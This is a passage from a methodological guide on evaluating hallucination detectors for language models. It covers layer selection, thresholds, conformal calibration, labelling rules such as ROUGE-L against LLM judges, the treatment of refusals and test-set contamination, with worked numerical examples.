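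Researchers in other fields had already noticed the problem of uncounted validation labels. Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, pointed out that researchers often tuned such models on validation sets much larger than the labelled training set. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, objected to studies that gave a language model a handful of examples but used many more to choose the prompt. They tested two ways of choosing prompts with the handful alone, cross-validation and a criterion based on data compression. On average, prompts chosen by either method performed only slightly better than randomly chosen ones and much worse than those chosen with a large held-out set.

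*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studied image classifiers meant to work on unfamiliar kinds of images, and concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. By that standard, the 100 validation pairs are part of HaloScope. A paper that takes this route can claim that its detector works with a stated number of labelled answers from the target dataset, as long as that number includes every label used for training, choosing settings or deciding when to stop.

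### FEPoID, a rule for choosing the layer

A rule that computes the setting from unlabelled data can replace the development set. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* introduces one such rule, FEPoID (First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension).

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the smallest number of features that can describe them without losing much information. For example, points on a curved sheet have three coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of two. FEPoID estimates the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each layer, treating each answer as one point. For every point, it finds the distances r₁ and r₂ to the nearest and second-nearest other points. If the points fill d dimensions, the probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds a number x is x⁻ᵈ. The median ratio is therefore about 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in 20. Because the ratios depend on d in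 this way, FEPoID can estimate d from them without any answer labels.

In the researchers' experiments, the intrinsic dimension usually rose to a peak in the middle layers and later to another, often higher peak near the output. They suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning, which helps detect hallucinations, and the second reflects the wording of the next token. FEPoID checks the peaks in order, starting from the first layer. It skips a peak if the intrinsic dimensions of the next w layers rise at every step and end higher than the peak, and it chooses the first peak it doesn't skip.

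Suppose that a model with 12 layers has these intrinsic dimensions:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 8 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 16 | 18 | 17 |

The peaks are at layers 2, 6 and 11. With w set to 3, the rule skips layer 2 because the next three values, 9, 11 and 13, are rising. It keeps layer 6 because the values after it fall. Choosing the layer with the highest dimension would give layer 11. With w set to 7, the rule would choose layer 2 because the values don't rise continuously from layer 3 to layer 9. A longer window therefore makes the rule less likely to skip an early peak.

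The researchers compared FEPoID with six other ways of choosing a layer. For each method, they trained a probe, a small classifier, on the chosen layer's activations and measured its AUROC. The table shows the average AUROC for four of the six alternatives over five question-answering and two summarisation datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

| Layer chosen by | Llama, questions | Mistral, questions | Llama, summaries | Mistral, summaries |
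|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEPoID | 0.7253 | 0.8531 | 0.6080 | 0.7711 |
| Lowest error on labelled validation data | 0.7250 | 0.8457 | 0.5910 | 0.7116 |
| Straightest path of activations from token to token | 0.6970 | 0.8472 | 0.5708 | 0.7409 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.6843 | 0.8071 | 0.5997 | 0.7342 |
| Most consistent training signal | 0.6028 | 0.7436 | 0.5501 | 0.7098 |

The choice of layer clearly matters, since the worst criterion lowers the score by 0.12 on Llama's answers to questions. FEPoID and validation error tie there on average, but FEPoID scores 0.035 lower on TriviaQA and 0.021 higher on SQuAD. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, because each test set has 10,000 answers. FEPoID's clearest advantage is on summaries.

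FEPoID needs no training or labels, but the probe needs both. The researchers trained the probe on 9,000 labelled answers for each question-answering dataset and used 1,000 more to choose which trained version to keep. Anyone following this procedure already has the labels needed to compute validation error, so FEPoID only saves computing time. Examining all 32 layers of the Llama model took about 10 seconds with FEPoID and about 30 with validation error. FEPoID would be more useful for a detector that fits no weights, such as EigenScore, which uses a fixed middle layer. But the best layer for a trained probe may not be the best one for EigenScore, so FEPoID would need to be tested separately for that use.

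The window w is another setting, with a value of 7 for most of the models and 3 for the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers reserved their training and validation answers for choosing hyperparameters in general, but they give no reason for either value, so the data behind w is recorded as "unknown" in the form for settings. They report that AUROC changes little across a wide range of windows, although longer windows are visibly better on TriviaQA in one condition.

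The researchers designed FEPoID around a pattern of two peaks that they noticed in their models and datasets, after finding the six other criteria unsatisfactory. Its question-answering results should therefore be read with the same caution as those of TRE, whose formula came partly from its test datasets. The results on summaries are stronger evidence if the researchers fixed the rule before turning to summaries, but the researchers don't say whether they did. A paper that relies on FEPoID can claim that users need no labels to choose the layer, but to claim that the rule works on unfamiliar data, it would need results from datasets that played no part in the design.

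### Looking at outputs without labelling them

Reading unlabelled answers can also reveal a bad setting. In the FEPoID experiments, models could write up to 30 tokens per answer. Mistral usually stopped after a sentence, but Llama often continued to the limit. When asked whether two people had the same nationality, Llama began with "No", then said that both were American, and ended with "yes". In other examples, it repeated itself or drifted to another subject. A detector that uses the last token's activations then measures this extra text as well as the answer.

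The researchers addressed this by cutting each answer at the end of its first sentence. On Llama's answers to questions, this raised the FEPoID probe's average AUROC from 0.725 to 0.875 and semantic entropy's from 0.531 to 0.749. On Mistral's answers, the FEPoID probe's average rose only from 0.853 to 0.869. For Llama, cutting the answers improved AUROC more than the choice between most of the layer criteria did, and noticing the problem doesn't require judging which answers are true.

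Researchers should look for such faults on development questions and then apply the same fix to every detector. Otherwise the comparison has the same flaw as one between a tuned method and untuned baselines.

### Values carried over from other datasets

The third way is to choose a setting on some datasets and apply it unchanged to another. With several labelled datasets, researchers can leave out each one in turn, choose the setting with the best average score on the others, and test that setting on the one they left out.

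Suppose three layers have these AUROCs:

| Layer | Trivia | Reading comprehension | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

With trivia left out, layer 20 has the best average on the other two datasets, and it scores 0.70 on trivia. With reading comprehension or science left out, layer 16 has the best average, and it scores 0.74 on reading comprehension and 0.73 on science. The three held-out scores average 0.723. Oracle selection would give 0.76, 0.75 and 0.74, which average 0.75, or 0.027 higher.

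Published transfer results suggest how large this loss is for whole detectors. Park and colleagues trained TSV on TruthfulQA and tested it on TriviaQA, where it reached an AUROC of 0.798, compared with 0.840 when they trained it on TriviaQA. Du and colleagues found HaloScope's directions on TriviaQA and used them for TruthfulQA, which lowered the AUROC from 0.786 to 0.763, though they still trained the final classifier on unlabelled TruthfulQA answers. Both papers single out these dataset pairs as successes, so the typical loss may be larger.

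A default from an earlier paper counts as carried over only if it was chosen on datasets other than those in the new evaluation. That is hard to ensure because researchers reuse a small number of datasets. For example, the HaloScope, TSV and FEPoID studies all include TriviaQA.

A paper that uses this method can claim that a user with no labels from the new domain can obtain the published score, which is the strongest claim of the three. The claim applies only to domains that resemble the ones left out, so results on three trivia datasets would be little evidence of how well a detector works on legal advice.

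### One threshold or several

The same three routes can also supply a threshold, for a system that flags answers or a paper that reports F1.

The worst option is to report the F1 at whichever threshold is best on the test answers, because even a detector with random scores can get a high F1 this way. A detector that flags every answer has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of answers that are hallucinated, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). If 70% of the answers are hallucinated, this is 0.82. A low enough threshold flags every answer, so the best F1 for any detector is at least 0.82.

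Researchers who choose thresholds on development data must also decide whether to set a separate one for each dataset. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for finding summaries that contradict their source, allows a separate threshold for each of six datasets, chosen on that dataset's validation data. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) uses a single threshold across the datasets of its broader benchmark, LLM-AggreFact. Results with separate thresholds estimate performance for a user who has labelled answers from the target domain, while results with a single threshold are closer to what a user without such labels would see.

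The two can give very different results when a detector's scores shift between domains. Consider eight answers:

| Domain | Scores of correct answers | Scores of hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| Medicine | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.9 |

Within each domain, the AUROC is 1, and thresholds of 0.3 for trivia and 0.75 for medicine classify every answer correctly. But no single threshold classifies more than six of the eight answers correctly. When the domains are pooled, the AUROC falls to 12/16, or 0.75, because the correct medical answers score higher than the hallucinated trivia answers. Many papers report the average AUROC over datasets, which would still be 1 here. Researchers can detect the problem by also computing the AUROC on the pooled answers.

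### Conformal calibration

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, set thresholds by conformal calibration, which limits how often a detector flags correct answers. The method needs a calibration set, made up of scores for cases known to be correct. For a new answer with score t, it computes

p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least t) / (1 + size of the calibration set).

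The detector flags the answer if p is no higher than the chosen limit on false alarms.

Suppose the calibration set has 99 correct answers and the limit is 10%. For p to be at most 0.10, no more than nine calibration scores can be at least t, so t must be above the 90th smallest calibration score, which becomes the threshold.

The guarantee holds because, if the new answer is correct and comes from the same source as the calibration answers, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are ranked. It will therefore be in the top ten 10% of the time, regardless of how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is.

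The 10% is an average over all the calibration sets a researcher might have drawn. Across sets of 99 answers, the true rate of false alarms has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so rates of 7% or 13% would not be unusual. With 999 answers, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. A stricter limit also needs a larger set, because the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1) for a set of n answers. With a limit of 1%, the detector can't flag anything unless the set has at least 99 correct answers.

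Li, Magesh and Veeravalli use this approach to combine four existing scores, including semantic entropy. Each score gives a p-value, and the method sorts the four from smallest to largest. It flags the answer if any p-value is at or below its cutoff. For an overall limit of 10%, the cutoffs are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048, before a further adjustment for the calibration set's limited size. With these cutoffs, p-values of 0.020, 0.030, 0.035 and 0.200 lead to a flag because the third is below 0.036, although the first two are above their cutoffs.

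In the experiments, however, the researchers adjusted these theoretical limits until the rate of false alarms met the 10% requirement. They set the thresholds of the single scores from the correct test cases in the same way, which makes the comparison fair. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the combination caught 88.0% of the hallucinated cases, while the four single scores caught between 57.3% and 86.6%. But the results don't show what rate of false alarms a user would get by following the published procedure.

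The method needs labels, although the researchers describe it as zero-resource and say that it needs no supplementary dataset. They calibrated it on 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly. A question qualified if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers shared enough words with the reference answer. Someone who starts with unlabelled answers would have to check more than 1,000 to find that many correct ones.

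The calibration answers must also be comparable to the answers the detector will later score. In the example with two domains, a threshold calibrated on correct trivia answers would be about 0.2 and would flag every medical answer, correct or not, so the false-alarm rate in medicine would be 100% despite an AUROC of 1.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli also tried calibrating on 3,000 questions drawn from both TriviaQA and CoQA. The share of hallucinated cases caught rose from 65.1% to 67.0% for Llama-3.1-8B on CoQA, but fell from 81.7% to 78.1% for Mistral-7B on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy showed no sign of a harmful shift between the two datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, its AUROC was 0.832 on CoQA, 0.922 on TriviaQA and 0.889 on both together. This is reassuring about mixing two question-answering datasets, but it doesn't establish that the limit on false alarms would hold under a larger shift,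 because the researchers again adjusted the limits to reach 10%.

### Flagging a fixed share of answers

Users can set a threshold from unlabelled scores by deciding in advance what share of answers to flag. If staff can check 20% of a chatbot's answers, for example, the threshold is the score that only the riskiest 20% exceed.

In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) used this idea to teach models when to abstain. They ranked training questions by the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer, then trained the model to reply "I'm not sure" to the lowest-ranked share and to keep its own answer to the rest. For comparison, they trained another version using labels to choose which questions it should decline.

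Before this training, 44.5% of the answers Llama-3.1-8B gave on the test were wrong. This fell to 16.4% with the label-free method and 14.9% with labels. Asaria and colleagues found no detectable difference between the two methods on any of six models. They note that this doesn't prove the methods equal, and with 700 test questions they could easily have missed a small difference.

The share depended on labels, though. To compare the methods fairly, Asaria and colleagues set it for each model so that the label-free version would answer about as many questions as the labelled version. The label-free version answered 38% of questions with Llama-3.1-8B but only 8% with Qwen3-1.7B, and a user without labels would not know which figure to aim for. The experiment supports the claim that the ranking needs no labels, but a user would have to choose the share on some other basis, such as the cost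 of checking answers.

Flagging a fixed share of answers also doesn't account for how many are wrong. If 5% of answers are hallucinated and the system flags 20%, at least three quarters of the flags are false alarms. If nearly every answer is wrong, flagging 20% misses most of the hallucinations. However, when all the scores in a new domain are higher, the user can recompute the threshold from unlabelled answers. Flagging the top half in each domain would sort all eight answers in the example correctly, but only because half of them are hallucinated.

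No choice of threshold can make up for a signal that misses confident errors. In the study by Asaria and colleagues, 36% of all items were wrong answers that the model gave too confidently for the signal to flag.

### Does detection require labelled false statements?

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem that may seem to rule out label-free detection. Their mathematical model contains a collection of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. A detector receives true statements from the actual world one at a time, and can check whether the language model can produce any given statement. After each step, it guesses whether the language model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guesses are always right.

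A small example shows why this can be impossible. The statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one possible world every statement is true, and in each of the others only the first n are true, for some number n. The language model can produce every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the first.

Suppose an opponent repeatedly shows the detector statement 1. If only statement 1 is true, the detector must eventually report that the model hallucinates. When it does, the opponent switches to statement 2 and repeats it until the detector reports hallucination again, then switches to statement 3, and so on. If the detector ever stops reporting hallucination, it fails in a world where only the statements shown so far are true. If it never stops, the opponent eventually shows every statement. The actual world is then the one where every statement is true, and the detector has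 wrongly reported hallucination infinitely many times.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that hallucinations can be detected from true statements alone only if a learner could identify the actual world from those same statements. Earlier work had shown that few collections of worlds allow this. The paper's example of the difficulty, the multiples of an unknown whole number, is invalid because a learner can succeed by guessing the smallest number seen so far.

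The result changes if the detector is also given false statements labelled as false. It can then check whether the language model can produce any of them. If the model hallucinates, one of its false statements will eventually appear among these examples. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this method works for every countable collection of worlds, and conclude that labelled false examples are essential for training detectors.

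The theorem has less bearing on practical detectors than this conclusion suggests. It concerns whether a detector can determine if a language model as a whole can produce any false statement. A practical detector ranks individual answers and can be useful with an AUROC of 0.75. The theorem also requires a detector to succeed in every possible world, even when the examples come in the least helpful order, whereas an evaluation measures average performance on a particular kind of question.

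The detector in the theorem also has less information. It has access to which statements the language model can produce, but not to how probable they are, how often repeated answers agree or what the activations are. Semantic entropy relies on this kind of evidence. The theorem doesn't rule out such a score being higher for most hallucinated answers than for most correct ones, and experiments show that it often is.

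The positive half of the theorem isn't a practical guide to collecting labels either. It assumes that the detector eventually sees every possible statement with a label, and it sets no limit on how long that may take. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs, so a researcher can't use their result to decide whether 32 labels are enough, or 100.

Conformal calibration can limit false alarms on similar data using only correct examples. However, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli note that this does not guarantee in advance how many hallucinations their method will catch. Measuring the detection rate requires answers known to be false.

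## How to fix the answer labels and find unseen test data

Even when a detector's settings were chosen without the test labels, its evaluation result is reliable only if those labels are sound. Researchers produce the labels with a procedure that has its own settings, such as an overlap measure, a cut-off or the wording of a judge's prompt. Changing these settings can move a detector's AUROC by more than 0.2, even though the detector's scores stay the same.

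If any model used in the experiment was trained on the test questions, the detector may do better than it would on questions that are new to all the models.

### A labelling rule that partly measures length

Many studies label answers with ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest series of words that appears in both the answer and the reference in the same order. Its F1 version is

ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

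A common rule counts an answer as hallucinated if this value is below 0.3.

*The Illusion of Progress*, by Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, gives examples of the rule failing. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer was "1813". The two texts share one word, so the value is 2 / (12 + 1), or 0.15, and the rule labels a good answer as a hallucination. Asked how many episodes a television season had, a model answered "23 episodes", while the reference was "24 episodes". These also share one word, so the value is 2 / (2 + 2), or 0.5, and the rule accepts the wrong answer.

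The first kind of error was more common. With a one-word reference, any correct answer of six words or more scores below 0.3, because 2 / (6 + 1) is 0.29. The rule therefore penalises a model for answering in full sentences.

### The same detectors with two sets of labels

Janiak and colleagues tested detectors on answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open, which comes from real Google searches. They labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and the 0.3 cut-off and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. On NQ-Open, 7.8% of Mistral's answers were labelled correct using ROUGE-L and 39.0% using the judge, so the two labels differed for at least 1,100 of the 3,610 answers.

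The table shows the AUROC of several detectors on NQ-Open with no worked examples in the prompt. Perplexity and length-normalised entropy use token probabilities. eRank measures how widely the activations spread, and the researchers adapted it for this task themselves.

| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
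| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.521 | 0.605 |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

Apart from answer length, the largest change is in perplexity's score on Mistral's answers, which falls from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues report a drop of 45.9%, but they divide by the lower score. The drop is 26.8 points, or 31% of the original score. Even so, perplexity loses about three quarters of its margin above chance.

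The choice of labels also changes the detectors' ranking. Among the five detectors tested on Mistral's answers, leaving out answer length, semantic entropy ranks fourth with ROUGE-L labels and first with the judge's. ROUGE-L doesn't inflate every score, so a reader can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. On Llama's answers to TriviaQA, for example, semantic entropy's score rises from 0.769 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.832 with the judge's.

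These figures may also be flawed. The full version of the table has 108 AUROCs, and none is below 0.5, although 12 are within 0.02 of it. Detectors that close to chance should fall below 0.5 about half the time. A likely explanation is that the researchers' program reversed a score's direction whenever this raised the AUROC, a choice that requires the labels. If so, the lowest AUROCs in the study are slightly too high, and one of perplexity's two results on Mistral may come from treating high perplexity as risky and the other from treating low perplexity as risky.

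### Which labels people agree with

To find out which rule was closer to the truth, Janiak and colleagues had three people check 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions.

| Labelling rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.832 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.565 | 0.142 |

Janiak and colleagues credit ROUGE with high precision in one passage, but their table shows that its precision is low. All eight figures in the table fit the following counts. People considered 70 of the 200 answers hallucinated, and the judge and ROUGE-L each caught 67 of them. The judge also flagged 24 correct answers, and ROUGE-L flagged 100. With these counts, the last column matches Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge agreed with people on 86.5% of the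 answers and ROUGE-L on 48.5%.

The result clearly favours the judge, but neither percentage is an error rate for ordinary answers, because the researchers chose cases where the two rules conflicted. Both rules flagged at least 64 of the same hallucinated answers, so the 200 cases can't all have been conflicts, although an appendix gives that impression. The sample also covers only one model and one dataset.

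Other automatic measures would not have solved the problem. Janiak and colleagues compared five of them, including BERTScore and SummaC, with the judge's labels. ROUGE matched the labels best, with an AUROC of 0.878 on Llama's answers and 0.825 on Mistral's when they used its value as a score. This means ROUGE ranks answers fairly well, and much of the labelling error probably comes from applying the same cut-off to short and long answers.

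### Answer length as a baseline

The detector in the last row of this section's first table measures only the length of the answer. With ROUGE-L labels, it has the highest average score over the three datasets, at 0.908 for Mistral and 0.790 for Llama, compared with 0.817 and 0.763 for EigenScore. A detector can therefore score well on such labels by responding to length, and EigenScore's correlation with length was above 0.8 for both models.

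Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no new claims. Four repetitions raised one detector's AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

With the judge's labels, length averages 0.64 on both models, while semantic entropy averages 0.712 on Mistral and 0.760 on Llama. Length still beats perplexity, eRank and two other detectors on Mistral. It does better with five worked examples in the prompt. The average length of the repeated answers then reaches 0.713 on Mistral, just behind semantic entropy at 0.732.

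With the judge's labels, semantic entropy beats average length in ten of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, ties in one and loses by 0.007 in the other. Janiak and colleagues' conclusion that simple length measures can match or exceed semantic entropy is therefore true only in isolated cases.

Answer length can help detect errors, because models tend to write more when they are wrong. In one experiment, incorrect answers were on average 2.2 times as long as correct ones when the prompt asked for brief answers, but the two lengths were almost identical when it asked for detailed answers. A length baseline needs no labels and almost no computation. If a detector can't beat it on the same answers, there is no evidence that the detector measures anything other than length.

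### Choosing the labels after seeing the scores

Suppose a researcher fixes every setting of eRank in advance and runs it on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The AUROC is 0.925 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.678 with the judge's labels. If the researcher computes both and publishes only the first, a choice based on test results has raised the score by 0.247, even though the detector's settings never changed.

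Choosing a labelling rule by comparing the AUROCs it produces is tuning, just as choosing a layer that way is. It is arguably worse, because a better layer may catch more false answers, while a more favourable labelling rule only changes which answers count as false. Three overlap measures, five cut-offs and three ways of treating refusals give 45 possible sets of labels for the same answers.

A poor labelling rule also does harm during development. Janiak and colleagues report that eRank looked promising in their early tests with ROUGE, but not when they used better labels. Researchers who use ROUGE-L labels to choose settings may select for sensitivity to length, much as training on BLEURT labels favoured HCPD when BLEURT also labelled the test data.

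Researchers can avoid this problem by settling the labels before they score any detector. They can have people label a random sample of development answers, compare the candidate rules with those labels, and keep the rule that agrees best. This is also a form of tuning, but it tunes the rule to agree with people, and it can't favour any detector because none has been run yet. If a rule agrees with people on 86.5% of 200 random answers, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, which is precise enough to reject a rule like ROUGE-L but not to separate two good judges.

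To document the labels, the form for recording settings needs rows for either the overlap measure and its cut-off or the judge's exact version and prompt, as well as a row for how refusals were treated. Results with a second set of labels are useful as long as the researchers have already named the main set.

### What to do with refusals

A reply such as "I don't have enough information to answer" contains no false claim, but it isn't a correct answer either. Janiak and colleagues count such replies as hallucinations, while Li and colleagues leave them out.

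An invented example shows how much this can matter. A detector gives two hallucinated answers scores of 0.8 and 0.5, and gives two correct answers scores of 0.6 and 0.3. The model also refuses to answer two questions. It words its refusals almost identically each time, so the detector, which looks for disagreement, gives them low scores of 0.2 and 0.1.

| Treatment of the two refusals | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
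|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Counted as hallucinated | 3 of 8 | 0.38 |
| Counted as correct | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |

If the detector had given both refusals 0.9, the last two rows would swap AUROCs. The effect therefore depends on the detector, so the way refusals are treated can determine which of two detectors ranks higher.

The number of refusals varies widely. In the study by Janiak and colleagues, Mistral refused 2 of 3,842 TriviaQA questions when the prompt had no examples, and Llama refused 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions when the prompt had five. Adding examples seems to have increased refusals, because Llama's total on NQ-Open rose from 139 to 692 with them.

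If a hallucination is defined as a false or unsupported claim, an evaluation should leave out refusals. The paper should report how many it dropped, because the detector gets an easier test if the model refuses every hard question. The judge's rules for labeling refusals can also conflict. In the judge prompt used by Li and colleagues, one example lists "I have no comment" among the acceptable answers to a question, so a model that gave that reply could be labeled "correct" under one rule and "abstention" under another.

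### Errors that the detector shares with the labels

Any labelling method makes mistakes, and their effect depends on whether the detector makes the same ones. If mistakes are random, they pull every AUROC towards 0.5. With equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers and a share f of the labels flipped at random, the measured value is

0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − 2f).

With 15% of the labels flipped, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.71, and one with 0.70 would score 0.64. Both scores are too low, but the better detector still ranks first.

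Shared mistakes can do the opposite. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRIVIA+, a dataset in which a model answers questions using supplied documents. Up to six people labelled each sentence of an answer. A commercial language model then labelled the same answers, and its labels matched the human ones 74.9% of the time.

The table shows the F1 of four detectors on both sets of labels.

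| Detector | Human labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with three examples in its prompt | 0.692 | 0.929 |
| Judge with an automatically improved prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.675 | 0.763 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on labelled answers | 0.663 | 0.708 |

The four score within 0.03 of one another on the human labels. On the judge's labels, the first two score much higher because they are closely related to the model that produced those labels and repeat its errors. A plain judge with no examples had an accuracy of 0.749 on the human labels, the same as the judge's labels, so it was probably the model that produced them. The researchers sensibly left its score on the judge's labels blank.

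A judge that labels the test answers should therefore come from a different model family than any judge used as a detector. This reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it, because different models may still make the same errors.

Human labels also contain errors. After two rounds of training, the annotators for TRIVIA+ were each right about 77% of the time, hardly better than the judge, and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues collected several votes because the long documents were hard to label. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) had three trained annotators label replies in real chats, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.591, but a single person labelled the second half of the dialogues. Because human checking varies so much, a paper should state how many people saw each answer and how often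 they agreed.

### When a model has met the questions before

A zero-shot detector may use a model that was trained on the test questions and their answers, even if its prompt contains no labelled examples. This contamination includes paraphrases, translations and discussions of test questions as well as exact copies, according to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026). It can also occur after the main training phase. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that developers fine-tune models on data that may resemble evaluation tasks, and that many don't disclose what they used.

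Contamination has different effects depending on which model has seen the questions.

Memorized reference answers directly help a judge used as a detector. If the judge has memorized that the reference answer to a TriviaQA question is "Portugal", it can check an answer against that, but it could not do this for a hospital's questions. Memorization adds little for the judge that produces the labels, because the researchers give it the reference answer anyway.

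Contamination in the answering model can raise a detector's AUROC in a less obvious way. Suppose the model has memorised half of the questions it answers correctly. It repeats those answers with complete confidence, so a detector based on agreement gives them all lower hallucination scores than any hallucinated answer, for an AUROC of 1. Among the questions the model has not memorised, the detector has an AUROC of 0.70. Each group contains half of the correct answers, so the overall AUROC is (1 + 0.70) / 2, or 0.85. On new questions it would be 0.70. The detector measures confidence equally well in both cases, but confidence predicts correctness better when the model has memorised some of the answers.

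Contamination means that the model has memorized the test items themselves, which makes it more reliable on the test than on other questions of the same difficulty. Learning facts in training is not contamination. A model should be able to name the author of *Hamlet*, and a detector should give that answer a low hallucination score.

### What is known about TruthfulQA and TriviaQA

TruthfulQA's questions are particularly likely to have been seen before testing. All 817 have been on a public website for five years, since *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced them. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) notes that the dataset was intended for zero-shot use and has no training, development or test splits. Every team that needs development data has to make its own split, so one paper's development questions may be another's test questions. The dataset also includes wrong answers, so a model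 could have learned the typical false replies along with the true ones.

There is less direct evidence of contamination than the warnings suggest. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports signs of contamination in TruthfulQA, but bases this on an earlier study. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) began with 14 candidate models and dropped four after detecting contamination, but does not specify which of its benchmarks, which included TruthfulQA, were affected. It kept Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which many detector studies use. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published estimate of how much of TriviaQA current models have seen.

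A dataset's age alone doesn't prove that a model saw it in training. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched several training collections for 82 datasets, counting a question as present only if all its parts appeared in one document. Most of the datasets were absent, though a few were present almost in full.

### Tests for prior exposure

If the training data is public, researchers can search it for test questions. The developers of GPT-3 looked for runs of 13 words that also appeared in test questions. *WinoWhat* (2025) notes that this method requires the complete training data and can miss rephrased questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) makes exact searches practical on web-sized collections. It reports finding test questions in blogs and papers that quoted them as examples, and in online quizzes that had copied them. Researchers can also look up a dataset in the *Data Contamination Report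 from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024), which compiles 566 entries on 91 datasets and records which portion of each dataset turned up in which collection or model.

Most commercial models and many public ones come without their training data, so the remaining tests examine how the model behaves.

- **Guessing a hidden option.** The researcher hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. A wrong option is hard to guess word for word, so success suggests memory. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes commercial models doing this with high accuracy. The test suits the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, but not TriviaQA, which has no options.
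- **Adding examples to the prompt.** *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a method called CoDeC, which compares the model's confidence in a text with and without other examples in the prompt. The examples usually raise confidence in unfamiliar text and lower it in memorised text. The dataset's score is the share of items for which confidence falls. CoDeC needs token probabilities.
- **Raising the temperature.** In experiments with deliberately contaminated models and mathematics problems, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that random sampling at high temperatures hurt contaminated models more than others. Its authors suggest building a test on this, which nobody appears to have tried on factual questions. The finding deserves attention here because semantic entropy and similar detectors rely on answers sampled at high temperatures.

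A positive result from a contamination test is more informative than a negative one, because a model that tests negative may still have seen the questions. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which tests based on token probabilities gave weak signals for modern models and small changes in wording changed the result.

### New questions, new models and new domains

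Tests of whether a model has already seen the data are unreliable, so data that the models could not have seen provides stronger evidence. The questions, the answering model or the domain can be new, and each kind of newness supports a different claim.

New questions of the same kind show whether a score depended on memorization or on luck with the old test set. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a study in which GPT-4's results dropped steeply on medium and hard competition problems published after its training data ended. A hallucination detector should be tested on new questions about facts that predate the end of the model's training data. Questions about last month's news would mostly test whether the detector can flag answers about topics missing from that data, which is easier than catching a plausible mistake about something the model partly learned.

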